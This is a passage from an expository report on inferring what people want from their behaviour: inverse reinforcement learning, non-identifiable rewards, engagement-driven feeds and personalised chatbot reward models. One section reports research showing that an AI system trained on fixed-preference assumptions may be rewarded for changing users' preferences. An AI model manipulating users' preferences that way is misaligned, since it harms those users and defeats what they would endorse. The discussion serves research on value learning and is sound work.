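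Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about mid-1938 the young Samuelson favoured treating utility as a ranking of options, and rejects the common view that he wanted to rid economics of utility. Revealed preference theory in its strict form does go further. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older models derive choices from preferences, whereas revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference as a formal way of representing them. On this definition, a complete record of Ana's choices trivially determines her preferences, because they are only a summary of it. But the summary can't explain why she stays in, or show whether she wishes she didn't.

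Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that choices reflect more than preferences. In one of his examples, a boy lets another choose between a large apple and a small one, then complains when the other boy takes the large one. Asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one, and the second points out that this is the one he got. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, although he would rather have eaten the large one.

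Politeness can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. A dinner guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two, so she chooses nothing over an apple in one case and does the opposite in the other. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Her choices are consistent if the record distinguishes "an apple" from "the last apple", but the analyst has to know that this distinction matters to her.

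### What one decision reveals

Economists and computer scientists later built much the same model of how people make decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In both, a person is always in some state, which covers everything relevant about her situation, such as the time, her bank balance and how tired she is. She chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. She tries to maximise her total reward over time, though she may give less weight to later rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from the states and actions.

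People don't always do the same thing in the same state, so the model has to allow for variation. Economists usually attribute this variation to influences the analyst can't see, while computer scientists usually attribute it to some randomness in the choice itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions the two accounts predict exactly the same records. So even unlimited data wouldn't show whether Ana goes out on some evenings at random or for reasons her log omits.

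Both accounts lead to the noisy-choice rule from the start of this report. If Q(a) is the total value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the value of what the person expects to follow, then

log(P(a)/P(b)) = β × (Q(a) − Q(b))

where β again measures how consistently she picks the better option. Suppose Ana stays in on 73% of her free evenings and goes out on 27%. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so β times the difference in value is 1. If β is 1, the difference is also 1. If Ana chooses carelessly and β is 0.1, the difference is 10. Analysts often set β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of measurement.

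The record also doesn't determine the level of the values. Staying in and going out could be worth 1 and 0 to Ana, or 101 and 100, so both might delight her or both might bore her. Neither gap in the record matters much for predicting her next free evening, but both matter for comparing people. If Boris also stays in 73% of the time, he may care ten times as much as Ana does and choose ten times as carelessly. The same problem arises within Ana's own record if she thinks harder about some decisions than others. She might also pick one brand of crisps 73% of the time while caring less about crisps than about her evenings.

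The analyst would learn even less if Ana always made the same choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that someone who always takes the best action reveals which action they prefer, but not how strongly. If Ana never went out, the difference in value to her between staying in and going out could be 5 or 500.

### Pleasure now or later

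Even with β fixed, the difference of 1 combines the value of the evening itself with the value of what follows it. Suppose that if Ana goes out, she misses the last bus, walks home and wakes up tired, and if she stays in, she wakes up rested. For simplicity, suppose also that she cares about nothing beyond the next morning and gives that morning full weight. Here are three possible versions of Ana.

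| What Ana likes | Staying in, compared with going out | Waking rested, compared with waking tired | Evenings in now | Evenings in once a late bus runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evenings | +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Rested mornings | 0 | +1 | 73% | 50% |
| Company, but she dreads tired mornings | −2 | +3 | 73% | 12% |

In every row the total advantage of staying in is 1, so all three versions of Ana leave the same record, however long it runs. The late bus lets her go out and still wake up rested, so only the first advantage of staying in remains. An assistant deciding whether to tell her about a weekly choir would need to know which of the three sets of preferences she has.

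The rows differ by what computer scientists call a potential. An analyst can give each state any number Φ and treat it like the deposit on a bottle: Ana pays the deposit when she enters the state and gets it back when she leaves. Her immediate rewards change, but the refunds cancel the payments, so no option gains on any other. In symbols, the new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

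where s is the current state and γ is the weight she gives to the next step, which is 1 here. Starting from the first row, a deposit of 1 on waking rested turns the reward for staying in from 1 to 0 and adds 1 to the morning, which gives the second row. A deposit of 3 gives the third.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding a potential to a reward function never changes which behaviour is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that all the reward functions that fit a given record under the noisy-choice rule differ only by potentials, assuming that the analyst already knows β, γ and how actions lead from one state to the next. Kang traces an equivalent result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

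With 1,000 states and five actions in each, the reward function contains 5,000 numbers. The probabilities of the five actions in each state must add up to 1, so the record supplies only four independent facts per state, or 4,000 in all. This leaves 1,000 numbers, one for each state, that can take any value.

If β is 1, one of the fitting rewards is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action, log π(a|s). For Ana, this is log 0.73, or −0.31, for staying in and log 0.27, or −1.31, for going out. The formula fits any record perfectly, even that of someone who walks into a wall every evening, because it restates the frequencies as rewards. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, this reward makes every state worth exactly zero. It therefore predicts that Ana will behave the same way whatever her actions lead to, so the late bus would make no difference to her choices.

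This elaborates the rule "the same as last week" and can fail in the same way. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the person considers only immediate rewards. They also stress that any reward that fits a person's behaviour is enough to imitate her in familiar surroundings, but predicting what she will do in changed surroundings requires the right reward.

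Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods arbitrarily pick one of the rewards that fit the record and treat it as correct. They suggest choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, and reporting how bad that case is. In Ana's example, the advantage of staying in after the late bus arrives is 1, 0 or −2. The safest single estimate is −0.5, which could be wrong by as much as 1.5. Reporting the possible error is more useful than a confident guess, but the analyst has to limit the possibilities first, because without a limit on the deposit the error could be arbitrarily large.

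Observing more evenings of the same kind won't tell the three Anas apart, but observing Ana when going out has different consequences could. Cao and colleagues explain this, as do Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Rational, perverse or aimless

All three Anas are assumed to usually do what suits them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. A pair fits if it produces the recorded behaviour. Any reward function can belong to a fitting pair, because one possible planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

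Three pairs are especially simple. Suppose that Ana stays in every weekday evening and goes out every Saturday.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else |
| Aimless: does what Ana does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

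Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to choose among the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

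Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a realistic explanation from its opposite. The best account of Ana's choices describes what she wants and how she goes about getting it. Reversing both parts gives an account of a woman who wants the opposite and makes mistakes exactly where the first Ana chooses well. This account fits the record equally well and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that realistic pairs are more complex than the three in the table. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price Ana will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems smaller for wine. It would also have to specify which acts count as mistakes, which people judge differently across cultures, between individuals and even over one person's lifetime. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since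 nobody has a formal definition of a realistic pair. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program.

The ordinary Ana and her opposite would do the same thing in every situation, so observing her in more varied conditions wouldn't distinguish them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that discusses the paper, notes that scientific theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. Preferences are different because an assistant also acts on them. An assistant that mistook Ana for her opposite would fill her diary with the invitations she most wants to avoid. A model could therefore reach the second grade of success, predicting behaviour in new situations, and still be exactly wrong about what she would endorse.

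Like most people, Ana probably acts against some of her wishes, but not all of them. When she watches television until one in the morning, she may be enjoying it more than she would enjoy sleep, or she may want to go to bed and fail to do so. An analyst who assumes the same explanation for every late night will get her preference backwards whenever the other explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that the analyst also needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

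### When the aim is known

Knowing what an agent wants may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system whose observer sees its decisions, their results and the score it tries to maximise. They assume that the system always makes the decision it expects to score best, and knows exactly what its decisions lead to in the conditions where the observer has watched it. Any log of Ana's life would give an analyst less information than this observer has.

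In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the record, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B works for all. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at this level. The record doesn't show how well A and B would work for the other 60% at this blood pressure, so the system's choice depends on what it believes about them. Here are two sets of beliefs that fit the same record.

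| Successes per 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 whose blood pressure was already at this level | 20 | 40 |
| The other 60, on the first set of beliefs | 0 | 40 |
| The other 60, on the second set of beliefs | 60 | 0 |
| Total, on the first set of beliefs | 20 | 80 |
| Total, on the second set of beliefs | 80 | 40 |

A system with the first set of beliefs would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. Watching a system in the old conditions, however long, would not show which set it holds.

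Behaviour does set some limits on what the system might decide. In the worst case for B, the system believes that all of the other 60 would recover with A and none with B, which puts B behind by 40 successes per 100. In the best case, it believes the reverse, which puts B ahead by 80. The observer can rule out a decision only when this whole range lies on one side of zero. If more than two thirds of the recorded patients had already been at the new blood pressure level, with the same success rates, B would be ahead whatever the system believed about the rest. Prediction therefore depends on how much of the new situation the record already covers.

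The limits widen if the assumptions are only roughly true. When Bellot and colleagues allow the system's beliefs about the familiar conditions to be slightly wrong, the range grows to between 55 behind and 88 ahead. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know how, the record doesn't rule out any decision.

The theorems concern AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who acts on beliefs. Suppose an analyst knew that Ana wants company and rest equally. In a city where she knew nobody, her decision about whether to join a club would still depend on how she expected strangers to treat her, and the record of her choices at home might contain little evidence of that. The theorems count every set of beliefs that fits the record, however odd, so they describe what an observer can be sure of from behaviour alone. An observer who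 can safely dismiss the odd beliefs may predict much better.

### What ordinary assumptions add

People do work out what others want, often from very little evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann find this hopeful. Different people often agree about what a third person wants and where she is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. If researchers could find a small set of these assumptions and build it into their methods, they might be able to infer the rest from data. Anyone who knows Ana would assume that she mostly likes what she chooses, dislikes exhaustion and isn't trying to make herself miserable. These safe assumptions rule out the anti-rational and aimless explanations of her life as a whole.

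Economists already rely on such assumptions to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues studied Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had changed so little that past data couldn't show the effect of lowering it. The researchers assumed that car owners act rationally, estimated their preferences under the existing tax, and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on the researchers' assumptions, which only a real change in the tax could test.

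The method has worked in practice for recommending routes. Researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travel suits the method because the alternatives are on the map, nearly everyone wants to arrive without much trouble, and the traveller's destination is known, whereas there is no agreed goal for Ana's evenings.

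Other assumptions rule out some possible rewards by fixing part of the reward in advance. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, at a cost assumed in advance. Kang shows that the record then determines all the other rewards, as long as the analyst also knows β, γ and the effects of each action. He calls the anchor a normalisation, since it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent.

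In Ana's case, however, the forecast depends on the anchor. Suppose the only thing she can do in the morning is get up. An analyst who sets the reward for getting up at zero, whether she is rested or tired, assumes that tiredness doesn't bother her. This gives the first row of the table, which predicts that the late bus will change nothing. An analyst who sets the reward at 1 when she is rested and 0 when she is tired gets the second row. The record fits both, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose one anchor over the other. The analyst can't look up how much tiredness bothers Ana, as a bus company can look up the price of an engine.

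Another approach is to favour rewards with a simple form. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity, which here means assuming that rewards rarely change over time. This counts against explanations in which Ana's tastes shift from week to week. It doesn't help an analyst choose between the three Anas, since each one's tastes stay the same, and it could mislead the analyst about someone whose tastes change often.

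Ordinary assumptions are therefore much better at ruling out absurd explanations than at choosing between sensible ones. All three Anas in the table are plausible. Assumptions strong enough to choose between them may be wrong, and such errors do practical damage when companies use clicks to infer what people want.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx offers the most ambitious reply. He accepts that many sets of values can fit the same behaviour, but argues that a person's values are connected, so a machine could infer some of them from others instead of learning them one by one. As evidence, he says he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight.

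He argues that the usual form of reward functions hides this structure. If a woman gets vaccinated, a standard method may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It can't represent that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu, so it can't use her choice to predict how she would respond to other ways of avoiding flu. A model of Ana that included the link between going out, missing the bus and waking up tired could predict how much a late bus would matter to her.

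Beliefs can also explain choices that seem to reveal preferences. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who already knows that he hates anchovies will suspect a mistake. Bayesian methods make this reasoning precise by giving each combination of values and beliefs a starting probability and updating it as evidence comes in. If two combinations predict every act equally well, however, the evidence never changes their relative odds, so which one the analyst favours depends on the starting probabilities.

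The structure has the same weakness. De Font-Reaulx's formula adds an outcome's worth in itself to the worth of what it makes more likely, but a choice reveals at most the total. The flu jab valued at 15 earlier in this report could get all of that value from lowering the risk of flu, or some of it from pleasing a worried parent. Ana may spend her evenings at home purely for the quiet or purely for the sake of the next morning. An analyst still has to know which things she values for their own sake and what she believes the other things make more likely.

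The scorpion case is easy because nearly everyone wants to avoid being stung and believes that scorpions sting. The same reasoning gives good reason to expect machines to learn that people don't want catastrophes, even unprecedented ones, which is the use that concerns de Font-Reaulx most. It is much less informative about the values on which people differ. For example, the scorpion case doesn't help predict whether Macron's cousin would rather spend the evening alone or at a party.

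De Font-Reaulx also cites a large body of neuroscience that explains much of human motivation by calculations of expected value. This supports the claim that people's values have this kind of structure, but it doesn't reveal what any one person values. Not every act fits the structure either, since Ana may reach for the remote out of habit, with no further value behind it. His approach would help an assistant most if it already knew something about how Ana sees her choices. One message in which she complained about the walk home would be stronger evidence than another ten years of evenings without a late bus.

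## What do clicks, viewing and ratings say about what people want?

Companies that run online feeds infer preferences from behaviour on a far larger scale than any economist does. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it. Ranking this way treats engagement as a sign that someone wants to see something.

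Several sets of preferences can fit the same record, even when the analyst is right about how people choose. With clicks, the inference method also often rests on a wrong assumption about how people choose, which is called misspecification.

### How the layout of a screen becomes a preference

Impulses, habits and screen layouts tend to push people's choices the same way each time, so the resulting mistakes don't cancel out over a long record. The noisy-choice rule treats these mistakes as random, so a longer record only makes its wrong answer look more certain.

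Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders, in an imitation of Reddit's feed of popular posts. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices. The order made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or good they thought the posts were.

Suppose two equally good posts get 100 and 60 clicks because of where they appear. An analyst who applies the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 will score the first post 0.51 higher (the natural logarithm of 100/60). If the platform then keeps that post at the top because of its score, the next month's clicks will seem to confirm the mistaken score.

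The noisy-choice rule can fit almost any record, so the analyst may see no sign in the calculation that the rule is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if people choose in some other way, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs.

Platforms can correct for the effect of layout on clicks because they know where each post appeared and can shuffle the order. Impulsive clicks are harder to correct for because the logs don't record which clicks Ana would later wish she hadn't made.

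### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who, to please a guest, refills the bowl of crisps the guest has just finished. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's only aim is likewise to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

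In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's gains count. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While she is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. She is still interested after each item with probability q, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average.

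Then she wants to leave. But each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one before she can act. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. So, on average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, a user doesn't open the app. Suppose Ana watches short videos, with W = 1 and v = 1.5. At first q is 0.9, so she wants ten videos and gains 0.5 from each.

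| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Videos that interest her for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A session of 15 videos may be worth either 7.5 or nothing to Ana, and its length doesn't show which. In the last row, she gives up the app. The platform would see one of its most active users watch steadily longer sessions and then suddenly leave.

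Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better videos. Suppose their value to Ana rises gradually from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1. Her benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when p is 0.5 and she watches 11 videos, before falling to zero at about 19 videos. A platform that aims for longer sessions therefore does her some good, up to a point.

The model shows how longer use and lower welfare can go together, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for Ana and can estimate in advance what a visit will be worth. Even if both assumptions hold, opening the app shows only that she expects to gain something, not how much. If she opens it out of habit, it doesn't show that she expects to gain anything.

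### Rushed choices

If impulse distorts the record, people should choose differently when they have time to think. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by asking 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty.

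Participants chose 17.8% of the films recommended by someone outside their group. When the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, people in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film, and those with more time were 1.4 points more likely. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices placed films from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while one trained on the unhurried choices placed them about one place higher.

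Ranking can enlarge a small bias. If two sets of films were otherwise identical, a 3-point difference in clicks would put every film in one set above every film in the other.

The evidence that hurry matters is weaker than the first experiment suggests. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, neither the rushed nor the unhurried men showed a significant preference for people like themselves, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the rushed men. Agan (2025) registered a larger repeat, also called *Automating Automaticity*, which plans to recruit 3,200 white men and includes a version with a one-minute limit. The repeat could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried choices, but it may miss the effect of a five-minute limit if the true effect is as small as the 1.7 points found in the first experiment.

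Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook, asking 662 American users how much they wanted to see posts in their News Feed. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, and users said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

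This fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in other ways, and nobody outside Facebook knows exactly how they work. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers asked people how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was.

### What people click on and what they ask for

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences more directly. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that the engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 American Twitter users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

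Users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than those in the other set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political posts, but not to what they wanted from Twitter as a whole.

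The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten posts each user said they wanted most. It contained less anger and fewer partisan posts, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents hardly fell. Some choices that look impulsive may therefore be ones people would also make when they have time to think. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to include.

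Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a system optimises for something other than clicks. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to build models that could predict both for a new person from which other articles that person was inclined to read or save.

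The main experiment had 6,488 participants. Some got a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, and others got one based on their predicted ideals. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations would have differed. All rows except the first use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
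| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

For example, the models for ideals were more likely to suggest an article on personal finance and less likely to suggest one about a celebrity paternity scandal. The result shows that behaviour can help predict what someone would ideally want, if other people have first said how the two are related. But participants read only one article and judged it straight away. Someone may feel better off after reading an article about pensions but never choose to open one.

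In the journal version of their Twitter study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay with the service. This is encouraging, but agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than a published trial, and users may stay for reasons that have little to do with what they value.

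### How much does a wrong model matter?

Small errors in the assumed model can have very large effects. Suppose Ana would never knowingly pick a horror film over a comedy, but her thumb slips once in a hundred such choices. The noisy-choice rule will score horror 4.6 below comedy, the natural logarithm of 99. If her thumb slipped once in a thousand choices, the gap would be 6.9. The gap depends on how often her thumb slips, not on how much she dislikes horror.

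Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved more generally in 2022 that some small departures from the assumed behaviour can cause errors of any size in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which departures the standard models can tolerate, and also concluded that a slightly wrong model can cause large errors.

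As an example of proportional errors, suppose another episode late at night is worth 1 to Ana, and the lost sleep makes her next day worse by 2. On reflection she would go to bed, since watching leaves her worse off by 1. In the moment, however, she gives the next day's loss only part of its full weight.

| Weight Ana gives tomorrow | Value of watching that an analyst infers | Value on reflection |
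|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | −1 |

An analyst who assumes that she values tomorrow as much as today gets her preference slightly wrong in the second row and backwards in the last row, where she watches on about 60% of nights. The encouraging part of Hong and colleagues' result is that a more accurate model would give a more accurate estimate of her preference.

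Some researchers have tried to learn people's biases and aims together. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, interviewed one of them, Owain Evans, who studied with Andreas Stuhlmüller how to infer the preferences of inconsistent people. Some biases follow a regular pattern. For instance, many people plan in the evening to exercise the next morning and then stay in bed. A model can therefore include how much weight a person gives to tomorrow, and estimate it from the record of their behaviour.

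Other cases are harder. Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going to the party might reflect a bias, or the person might value living for the moment. As with Ana's late nights in front of the television, we can't tell which from the record alone.

### A separate score for each user

Chatbot developers face the same difficulties when they fit a reward model, which scores answers, to people's judgements of which answer is better. To personalise the model, they can let the scores differ between users. Suppose one such model represents Ana's ratings as

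score = 2 × brevity + 1 × warmth

It might predict her next hundred ratings very well. But she may want short answers only because she reads them on her phone on the bus to work. If so, the 2 depends on where she reads, and would change if she started asking questions at her desk.

The two components are not unique either. The following formula gives every answer exactly the same score:

score = 1.5 × (brevity + warmth) + 0.5 × (brevity − warmth)

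A developer could label the first component "considerate" and the second "businesslike", and conclude that Ana is mostly considerate. No rating she could give would be evidence for one description over the other.

A model can also predict a person's choices correctly on average while getting every situation wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows that a model can match a whole population's answers perfectly while reversing those of the two groups that make it up. The same could happen within one person. Suppose Ana prefers the shorter answer 80% of the time at work and 20% of the time at home, and asks the same number of questions in each place. A model that swapped the two figures would still correctly predict that she prefers the shorter answer half the time overall.

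Wu and Bodhwani survey 70 works on reflecting people's differences in AI systems, and warn against confusing any such representation with the people it stands for. Before treating Ana's weight of 2 for brevity as a lasting disposition, a developer would need to test whether it holds on new subjects, in other settings and months later. Even if it did, it might reflect her taste rather than a value.

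Even experts' ratings can reflect haste. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that learns to predict the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers hope to capture their considered judgement.

### When the feed changes the person

So far, Ana's preferences have stayed the same while a system tried to learn them. But a feed can also change what she wants and then learn from her changed behaviour. Suppose she rates documentaries 8 out of 10 and celebrity gossip 4. A system shows her only gossip for six months, after which she rates it 9. If the system is designed to get high ratings in the long run, it has succeeded, though Ana might not have called this a success before the six months began.

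In a 2024 paper on preferences that an AI system can influence, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that training methods which treat preferences as fixed may reward a system for changing them. They then compared several ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, such as those she has at the start or those she has at each moment. Each way either risked rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious to be useful. A rule against all influence would also exclude influence that people welcome. For example, Ana may be glad that a friend taught her to like jazz.

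A platform's feed can influence what its users think and do, so the record of their behaviour can partly reflect that influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views on policy and current events. Afterwards, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

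Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people went on following the accounts they had found through it. Milli and colleagues used the accounts people followed as a baseline because following an account looks like a considered choice. They acknowledge that an algorithm gradually shapes this baseline too. An analyst who treats Ana's list of accounts as a record of her own interests may partly be seeing what the platform recommended to her years ago.

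These results concern opinions on current issues, which change more easily than values. The feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also found, in experiments on an imitation of YouTube, that brief exposure to slanted recommendations did little to polarise people. The evidence that feeds change what people do and see is stronger than the evidence that they change what people value, but changes in what people do and see are enough to distort a log of their behaviour.

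### The case for behavioural data

Behavioural data are plentiful, whereas few users answer surveys. They can also be hard to fake. Anyone can claim to love documentaries, but building a false viewing history would take hundreds of hours. A "like" takes a second, so it is much easier to fake.

People's statements also have faults. Milli and colleagues point out that economists have often trusted people's choices more than their answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Participants' ideals in the study by Khambatta and colleagues would have been the worse guide if the aim had been only to predict what people would read.

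People also can't always explain their choices. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. Rank influenced Chan and Saha's participants, but they rarely mentioned it. If Ana explains why she clicked on a post, she may sincerely give the wrong reason.

Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms ask a small sample of users what they want, find which kinds of content get more clicks than those answers would justify, and correct everyone's rankings accordingly. If people click on gossip far more than they say they want it, for example, a click on gossip should count for less.

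One proposal for cases where people's own answers are unavailable is to compare quick behaviour with slower behaviour. Suppose gossip scores 6 points above news when measured by how long people linger on posts, but only 4 points above when measured by what they share. If lingering is three times as automatic as sharing, and the bias grows in proportion to automaticity, then the bias adds 3 points to the lingering score and 1 point to the sharing score. Subtracting it from either score leaves a considered preference for gossip of 3 points.

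Both corrections depend on assumptions about how behaviour misrepresents what people want. The first works for Ana only if her clicks mislead in the same way as those of the people who answered the survey. If she reads celebrity gossip because she writes about it for a living, the correction will hide what she needs. The second treats the slowest, most deliberate choice as the true preference, although people also deliberate about how to impress others.

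## What has been recovered from people's digital traces?

A platform that corrects its click data for bias needs something to check the result against. Researchers who study digital traces, the records people leave by using phones and websites, have mostly used questionnaires for this. They give volunteers a questionnaire that scores a trait or value, collect their traces, and test whether a model can predict the score from the traces alone.

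### Likes and phone logs

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known early study. It covered more than 58,000 Facebook users and the things they had "Liked", such as bands, books and websites. The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of about 55,000 Likes. As *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* explains, they then compressed the columns into 100 components, which combine Likes that tend to occur together. Finally, they found the mix of components that best matched some users' scores and used it to predict the scores of others.

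Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model told them apart 85% of the time. The figure was 95% for a black and a white American, and 88% for a gay and a straight man. The model predicted personality less accurately. *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and actual scores on the Big Five traits, which means the model would put two random people in the right order on a trait 59 to 64% of the time. For openness, the prediction was nearly as accurate as a repeat of a standard personality test.

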